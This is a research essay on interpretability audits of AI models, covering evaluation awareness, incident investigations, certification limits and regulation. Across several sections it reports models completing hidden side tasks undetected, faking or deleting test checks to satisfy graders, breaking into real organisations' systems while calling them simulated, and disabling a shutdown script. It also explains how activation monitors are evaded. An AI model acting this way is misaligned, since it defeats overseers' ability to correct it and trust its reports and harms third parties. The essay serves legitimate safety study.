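An active feature for wrongdoing may restrain the model. When Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for passwords it had not been given, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing this feature made the model attempt the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the dangerous act and disapproval of it. A monitor can use such a feature to find transcripts worth reading, but its activation does not show whether it is making the act more or less likely.

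### Thoughts about graders and tests

Anthropic also checked for a simpler way the written reasoning might mislead: the model might encode information in its wording or punctuation. The researchers trained one copy of the model on reasoning it had written for maths problems and another on paraphrases of that reasoning, since paraphrasing should erase any code. The two copies did about equally well, so the model probably wasn't relying on a hidden code.

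A model's written reasoning can be readable but incomplete. In one experiment, researchers instructed models to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Given more room to think, Opus 4.6 wrote about the side task in nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught it. Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the main task and completed the side task undetected in about 4–5% of cases.

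Two training transcripts give examples of the omitted content. In one, the model used macros after the user had told it not to, and added an otherwise useless line, "No_macro_used=True". The verbaliser described this line as a trick to mislead an automatic check, though the model had written nothing about being graded. In the other, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, reasoning that deleting is different from modifying. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, and they included a worry about being penalised for the deletion.

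No SAE feature for graders was active in the second transcript. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here because its descriptions mentioned grading so often, and suspects that the SAE lacks the feature. But the instructions had said that most of the reward would come from making failing tests pass, so a verbaliser that only recovered the text could have produced some of the same descriptions. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about the grader affected what the model did in either case.

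To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns and had another model judge whether the description mentioned a test. In artificial audit scenarios, 7.6% of turns showed awareness in some form. *Section 4b*, a summary of this part of the card, breaks the figure down into 6.5% with internal awareness only, 0.8% with written awareness only and 0.3% with both. Anthropic also used real coding sessions as a control, which would have helped in the Opus 4.6 audit. The verbaliser suggested awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns in these sessions, or 0.3%, so the method doesn't flag awareness indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions, though, that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

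The researchers also suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched. As with Opus 4.6, this mainly made the model help with misuse more often. It still behaved better on average than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

### Scoring every transcript for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for general use. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 on several internal states. A score of 1 means the state is absent from the readouts. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state is not connected to anything the model does. Scores of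 6 or more mean the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action.

For evaluation awareness, the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more was higher than for Anthropic's other recent models:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these figures and criticises what the card does with them. One complaint is that it remains unclear how common awareness is. A transcript in which the model recognises the test but acts no differently should score 5 at most, so awareness of any kind could be well above 43%. Nor can the figure be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and uses a different method.

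cheema's more serious complaint is that the card says little or nothing about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or amount. By the definition of the scale, awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. But a judge inferred this from readouts, which cannot show that the model would otherwise have chosen differently. Even if the judge was right every time, the model might have become more cautious, or it might have taken a harmful step because it thought nothing was real. Suppressing the awareness in those transcripts and running them again would give some idea of the effect, with the same limits as the earlier steering experiments.

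### What Claude Mythos 5 believed about the internet

A model can also be dangerous when it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The incidents happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic said at the time that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation.

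In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of 5.1, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated.

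Much of the evidence about the model's beliefs came from behavioural experiments. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions. The experiment suggests that the model could recognise the evidence, but does not show that it did so at the time.

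The researchers also went back to the point just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still targeted outside systems in about 45% of runs, much as before. It gave up the original upload route in every run only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Its stated doubts evidently had little effect on its actions unless the evidence was conclusive.

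The researchers used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, to look for doubts the model had not written down. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. In sentences that described the environment as simulated without using words such as "probably" or "perhaps", activations resembled those that come before such words at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

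The NLA results are more striking but harder to interpret. The model described its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the NLA described a real page from the payments company Stripe. Anthropic excluded cases where nearby text used the word "real" or questioned whether the setting was genuine. However, the page did come from Stripe, so an NLA that recovered its contents might call it real even if the model had not considered whether it was. "Real" can also mean that a page loaded and worked. Anthropic gives no matched control for the 19% figure.

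The researchers also interrupted the transcript to ask the model whether it was doing harm. In 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that denied this, the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for instance as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description might only summarise the text. A description would be better evidence of bad faith if it included a reason that the model had left out of its answer.

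Anthropic concludes that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because the readouts are consistent with unspoken doubt, but none of them shows that the model knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic places more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. However, the answers also changed with the wording of the questions. When researchers described a question as private, the model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

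The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because it believed the reasoning's claims of a simulation.

### The other incidents

An unreleased research model lost access to its target partway through its exercise and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company there. The NLA descriptions suggested rationalisation at one point in the transcript, where the model had established that its connection was real but kept finding reasons to continue. Otherwise, the internal evidence gave no sign of doubts beyond those the model wrote down.

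The researchers later asked this model whether it would go on if it knew for certain the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This control is useful but may be too small. If it included only the other 15 of the 225 answers, a 5% rate of such signs would still produce none about half the time.

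Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote openly that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made no difference, but adding a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%. A direct instruction from the user cut it to zero. The researchers could therefore establish without reading activations that the model's mistake was about permission.

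In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has so far examined only the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. The model almost always described the systems as part of the exercise and never asked whether it had permission.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Mythos 5 also attacked real targets in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the model internet access. According to The Record, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target uses, on its own initiative. AISI reported signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", but said that its test design had partly enabled them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a developer rejected the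 malicious code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

Internal evidence could be especially useful here, because deception depends on what the model believed when it acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) promised an in-depth analysis, but the September assessment left this incident out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* described the review of AISI's transcripts as still pending that month. The findings on the PyPI incident cannot replace that analysis, because the instructions in that exercise said there was no internet access, which gave the model some reason to think that what it reached was simulated. In AISI's test, the access was deliberate, so the same model may have had different beliefs about what it was attacking.

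## What a circuit-level audit would have to prove, and whether to keep pursuing it

In the incident investigations, Anthropic had a record of what a model did and asked why. To certify a model, an auditor has to predict what it will do on prompts that nobody has written yet, which takes much stronger evidence than explaining one incident.

### Requirements for certifying a model

An attribution graph applies to only one prompt, and a dangerous behaviour may appear only on rare prompts. If an auditor traces 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds nothing wrong, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3% (3/n for n prompts). At an hour or two per graph, reading the 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million prompts, and a model with a secret trigger could still pass every one.

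Researchers could try to explain the model's behaviour on one kind of text at a time. A mathematician commenting on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) asked whether such local explanations might cover all the relevant data without combining into a global one. In that case, an auditor would need a reliable way to tell which explanation, if any, applies to a new prompt.

The auditor also needs a bound on what the explanation leaves out, because a low average error can hide large failures on rare prompts. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful ablations, the damage they found kept growing the longer they ran the search.

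An audit's rates of missed flaws and false alarms should both be known. AuditBench measures only missed flaws. Anthropic has measured errors in the monitors that read its models' transcripts. *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a second filtering stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases also discards most of the real problems.

A circuit-level audit must still work if the model's internal representations are misleading. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) tested whether attackers could hide harmful behaviour from detectors that read activations, including SAEs and probes. The attacks often cut a probe's detection rate for harmful cases from 100% to 0%, while the jailbreak still worked 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, hiding the activations made the model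 perform worse. People designed these attacks, but a model might learn something similar if its developers trained it to avoid whatever their detectors flag.

Finally, the audit has to be affordable and quick enough to repeat for every new version. Anthropic now reviews a model before using it widely inside the company, but Mowshowitz notes that the evidence comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions. A circuit-level audit would have the same problem if researchers had to train new dictionaries and interpret new graphs each time.

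### How little a clean result shows

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and let x be the probability that the audit would find such a mechanism if it existed. Assuming no false alarms, the probability that the mechanism exists after a clean result is

P(dangerous | nothing found) = p(1 − x) / (1 − px)

As an example, take p to be 10%:

| Chance that the audit would find the mechanism (x) | Remaining chance that it exists |
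|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

The 3% comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If a dangerous mechanism depended on one feature, equally likely to be any of the billion, reading the 30 million perfectly would hardly change the auditor's estimate. The 58% is the best success rate in AuditBench.

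A real mechanism would probably involve many features, and finding one might be enough to expose it. If it had 20 features, each with an independent 3% chance of being in the dictionary, the chance that the dictionary contains at least one would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A clean result would lower the estimated probability that the mechanism exists from 10% to 5.7%. This may be partly why incomplete dictionaries have helped auditors. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because SAEs and transcoders tend to miss the same sorts of things, such as rare concepts and unusual text. The auditor also has to recognise the feature.

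### Proving a bound from a mechanism

The strictest standard is a mathematical proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for small one-layer transformers that output the largest of several numbers. A model that takes four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy. But each extra number multiplies the count by 64, so testing every input is infeasible for a language model.

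A compact proof uses knowledge of the mechanism to avoid checking every input. These transformers attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it to the output. One kind of proof therefore considers only the largest number, the number in the last place and one smaller number, and assumes the worst case for the remaining places. This leaves at most 64³ (262,144) combinations to check. If the model gives the right answer even in the worst case for a combination, the proof covers every input with that combination.

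Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. A proof therefore tests the explanation as well as the model. Researchers who misunderstand the mechanism may get a weak bound, but they can't prove something false.

The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose an explanation leaves out three small parts of the model, each of which can change an answer's score by up to 0.2. On real inputs the changes may mostly cancel out, but without a reason why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total change of 0.6. If the right answer leads by only 0.5, the proof fails even though the model is correct. A large model has far more parts whose errors could add up.

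Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied one-hidden-layer networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but was only three times faster than checking every input. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analysed an MLP layer, the part of a network hardest to compress into a short proof. In a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, the researchers found that each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that these areas add up to approximate an integral. They used this to bound the MLP's behaviour without checking every neuron on every input.

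These networks are tiny, but many networks this small still have no full explanation. In January 2026, *AlgZoo* presented a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. A proof about a language model would also need a precise statement of what the model must never do. Nobody has a mathematical definition of deceiving a user that is comparable to the simple definition of the largest of four numbers.

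### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Developers who can't prove a model is safe have to argue from many kinds of incomplete evidence. Anthropic does this in its August 2026 Risk Report for Claude Mythos 5 and for "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model it uses only internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

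The report calls a computation inside the model misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for Claude, and if the computation could plausibly influence the output. Under this definition, a computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it with current tools. An internal audit would be the natural way to look for such computations, but most of Anthropic's evidence is about behaviour.

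The argument divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across many inputs, and unknown misalignment that depends on a particular context. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

Anthropic considers severe, hidden misalignment across many inputs very unlikely. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not show it, and when researchers deliberately trained models to be broadly misaligned, the misalignment was not subtle. Anthropic also thinks such misalignment would probably have shown up during training or in its alignment tests. It is less confident in ruling out misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

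These arguments treat finding no evidence of a problem as evidence that there isn't one. That is reasonable only if Anthropic would probably have noticed a problem, which means x must be high in the formula for a clean result. Anthropic therefore argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them get around its oversight without being noticed. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their chain of thought, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic accepts that if it is wrong about covert abilities, many of its other claims fail.

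But a model with strong covert abilities might recognise those tests and hide what it can do. Internal evidence helps here because NLA descriptions can suggest that a model has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz accepts that these descriptions provide some reassurance. They make the behavioural tests more believable, but most of the argument would remain if Anthropic removed the descriptions.

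Interpretability played a similar role in Anthropic's earlier argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument and set out its four general claims. Interpretability was one of several sources for the claim that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. The others included simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing.

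Mowshowitz agrees that these models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many inputs, but finds many of the supporting arguments weak and would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". One objection is that Anthropic did not notice its models hacking real systems during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old transcripts. This is direct evidence that x is lower than the argument needs, at least for evaluations.

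Newer models also make the claim about covert abilities harder to defend. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Behavioural tests are becoming less informative in another way. The Risk Report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), expresses less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than earlier reports did, because Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in capability. Internal evidence could therefore become more important to such arguments. Anthropic plans to make mechanistic interpretability a meaningful part of its alignment assessments before its models can automate AI research.

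### What outsiders can examine

A reader of the Risk Report can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence but can't check the evidence itself. To check a circuit, an outside reviewer would have to run experiments on the model's activations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

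Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own safety rules, provides for external reviews and covers how reviewers are chosen, when reviews happen and what access reviewers get. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request a review, but Mowshowitz reports that it did not request one for the August report. A METR staff member tested the monitoring of Anthropic's internal models and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. That test covered the company's safeguards and was not an independent examination of a model's circuits.

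European regulators have stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether its provider complies with the law when the provider's documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The wording seems broad enough to include activations, although the article does not mention them.

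The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access, including to activations and gradients where appropriate. Signing is voluntary, and a company generally chooses its own external evaluators. Neither the act nor the code requires a developer to explain a model's circuits. It is unclear how far these rules apply to a model like Model 2, because the act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market.

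California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It does not give those evaluators a right to examine a model's internals. Amodei argued in 2025 that governments should require companies to disclose how they use interpretability but should not yet require audits, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do.

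Companies also have security reasons not to send their weights to outsiders. Evaluators embedded in the company could avoid that problem, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covers the push for them. They would still need the company's dictionaries and tools, or enough time and computing power to build their own.

### The case for full understanding

Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The long-run aim was a kind of brain scan that would check models for deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would use it repeatedly, as doctors use scans to diagnose a disease and then to see whether a treatment is working.

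The main reason was that behaviour is poor evidence about a model that might be deceptive. Amodei compared judging such a model by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might tell you something, but you couldn't rely on it. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged companies to invest more in interpretability and governments to use export controls on chips to gain time.

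Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, argued more generally in December 2025 for trying to understand networks fully. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values from a running program and guessing what happened in between, or by following the program step by step in a debugger. Gao thinks current methods resemble printing values. Each experiment provides only a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they do when the question is whether a model is scheming.

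Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a safety method that has worked so far may stop working without warning. Developers have a better chance of predicting when it will fail if they know why it works.

Gao argues that increasingly strict tests can measure progress toward full understanding, which critics often call too vague to measure. For example, researchers can replace a feature's activations with those its description predicts and see whether the model still performs well. They can also remove everything outside a circuit under harsher conditions. By Gao's account, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. The work therefore has far to go, but the stricter tests will let researchers measure improvement for some time.

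Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 indirect-object circuit needed 26 whole attention heads, while some circuits in sparse models need about six neurons and attention channels for tasks of roughly similar difficulty. The comparison favours the newer work because its circuits come from models trained to be readable, as Gao partly acknowledges. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to use what researchers learn from it to make an interpretable GPT-2.

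### Google DeepMind's turn to narrower aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which can use any direction in the activations. In March 2025 it reported testing this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The SAE classifiers did worse than the probes, including on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, and the probes needed less compute. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models.

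Google DeepMind's researchers spent months making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but concluded that this was the wrong measure because it did not show what the SAEs could be used for. They still consider SAEs useful for finding something unexpected, such as a hidden goal. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead, like the pairs of prompts used to steer Sonnet 4.5.

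In December 2025 the team announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main aim. Under what it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. A partial explanation of the model is acceptable if it is enough for the task.

The team's example is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solves maths problems in a computer terminal. The model learns that it will be shut down when it asks for the next problem, and it can disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did, even after the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had a plausible explanation and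 a test of it without examining any activations.

Google DeepMind does not rule out full reverse-engineering working with more time, and it wants part of the field to keep pursuing it. But it thinks the work's intellectual appeal attracts more researchers than its likely value justifies. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, thinks the most ambitious version is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

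One commenter on the team's announcement objected that researchers can rarely explain in advance how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its later applications. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but recommends that researchers set a time limit and then check whether an idea has produced results.

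*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the new approach will slowly drive out work aimed at understanding. Studying internals takes extra resources, yet researchers who do it must compete with black-box methods on the same measure of success, so the work that survives will be whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The essay calls NLAs a poor compromise, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. This is a serious problem for certification, but it matters less if researchers use the descriptions only to decide what to test next.

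### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from its long-term effort to understand models completely. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thoughts that models do not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

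Google DeepMind changed course partly because its methods had produced disappointing results. Lindsey puts more weight on a growing need for interpretability. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers can learn less from the chain of thought. OpenAI has reported the same trend, saying that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is easier to misread or less informative for monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate and explain to the public. Since its September assessment, it has also published an investigation of the UK AI Security Institute's test.

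The new priorities are compatible with Amodei's 2027 goal, because a tool can detect problems reliably without a complete description of the model. But they change what would count as success. A monitor could catch most of the misbehaviour that developers know how to recognise and still provide little evidence about a mechanism that has never been active.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether a large model has a description that is both accurate and short enough to use. Gao expects researchers to find recurring patterns that make each model easier to explain than the last, and Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job also suggests that such a description may exist. A commenter on Gao's essay replied that models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. An auditor who answered one question at a time would still have to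 show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 make this difficult even in small models. Where several circuits fit the evidence equally well, a short description may not be the right one.

Researchers could test Gao's expectation by measuring how the size of an adequate explanation grows with the model. In the model families that inneratom-ai tested, the number of neurons needed per token grew with model size, which favours the sceptics. But inneratom-ai counted every neuron separately, and a good theory of recurring patterns might describe many of them at once.

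The two sides also disagree about how much small models can teach us about large ones. Google DeepMind worries that researchers who study toy networks or GPT-2 small will discover quirks that don't generalise, so it expects them to justify such projects more carefully. Gao's plan depends on findings at one model size holding at the next. The bracket-counting circuit supports this a little, since it predicted errors that ordinary models of similar ability also made. The support would be much stronger if a circuit in a small readable model predicted an unknown failure in a commercial one.

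The choice of approach also depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Google DeepMind's team thinks that it may arrive fairly soon and will probably resemble current models, so partial methods that work on current models are valuable now. Another commenter on Gao's essay would count ambitious research as promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI. If AI can do most of that work quickly, short timelines are a weaker objection to the ambitious approach. Automated labels have already made graphs easier to read, but labels that misstate what a group of neurons does would mislead an AI doing the research as easily as a human.

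Finally, nobody knows how long the simpler methods will keep working. The same commenter argued that using any internal signal to correct a model creates pressure during training to hide that signal, and that a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead. Another warned that in the worst case a model might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test. Developers can slow this by using monitors only to raise alarms and never to reward or penalise the model directly, though they will still tend to keep the training methods that set off fewer alarms. The chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it is already less informative in some newer models. If activation readouts deteriorate in the same way, developers who have only monitors will have little else to rely on.
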